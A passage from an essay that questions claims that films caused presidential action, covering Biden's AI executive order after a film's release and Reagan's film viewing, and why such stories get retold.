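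Reed did not say that the film caused the order. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House had announced that it was preparing one, and Biden had discussed the dangers of AI with company leaders in May. At most, the film could have made him keener on an order that his staff were already writing. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

People retell these stories because something important happened afterwards. Reagan watched several hundred films as president, and few people talk about the ones he didn't act on. Aides and film-makers also have reasons to repeat a good story, and a story about a film is better than one about months of staff meetings. Reagan's presidential library keeps a list of the films he saw, so a historian could check how often any of them led to a question like the one he asked Vessey.
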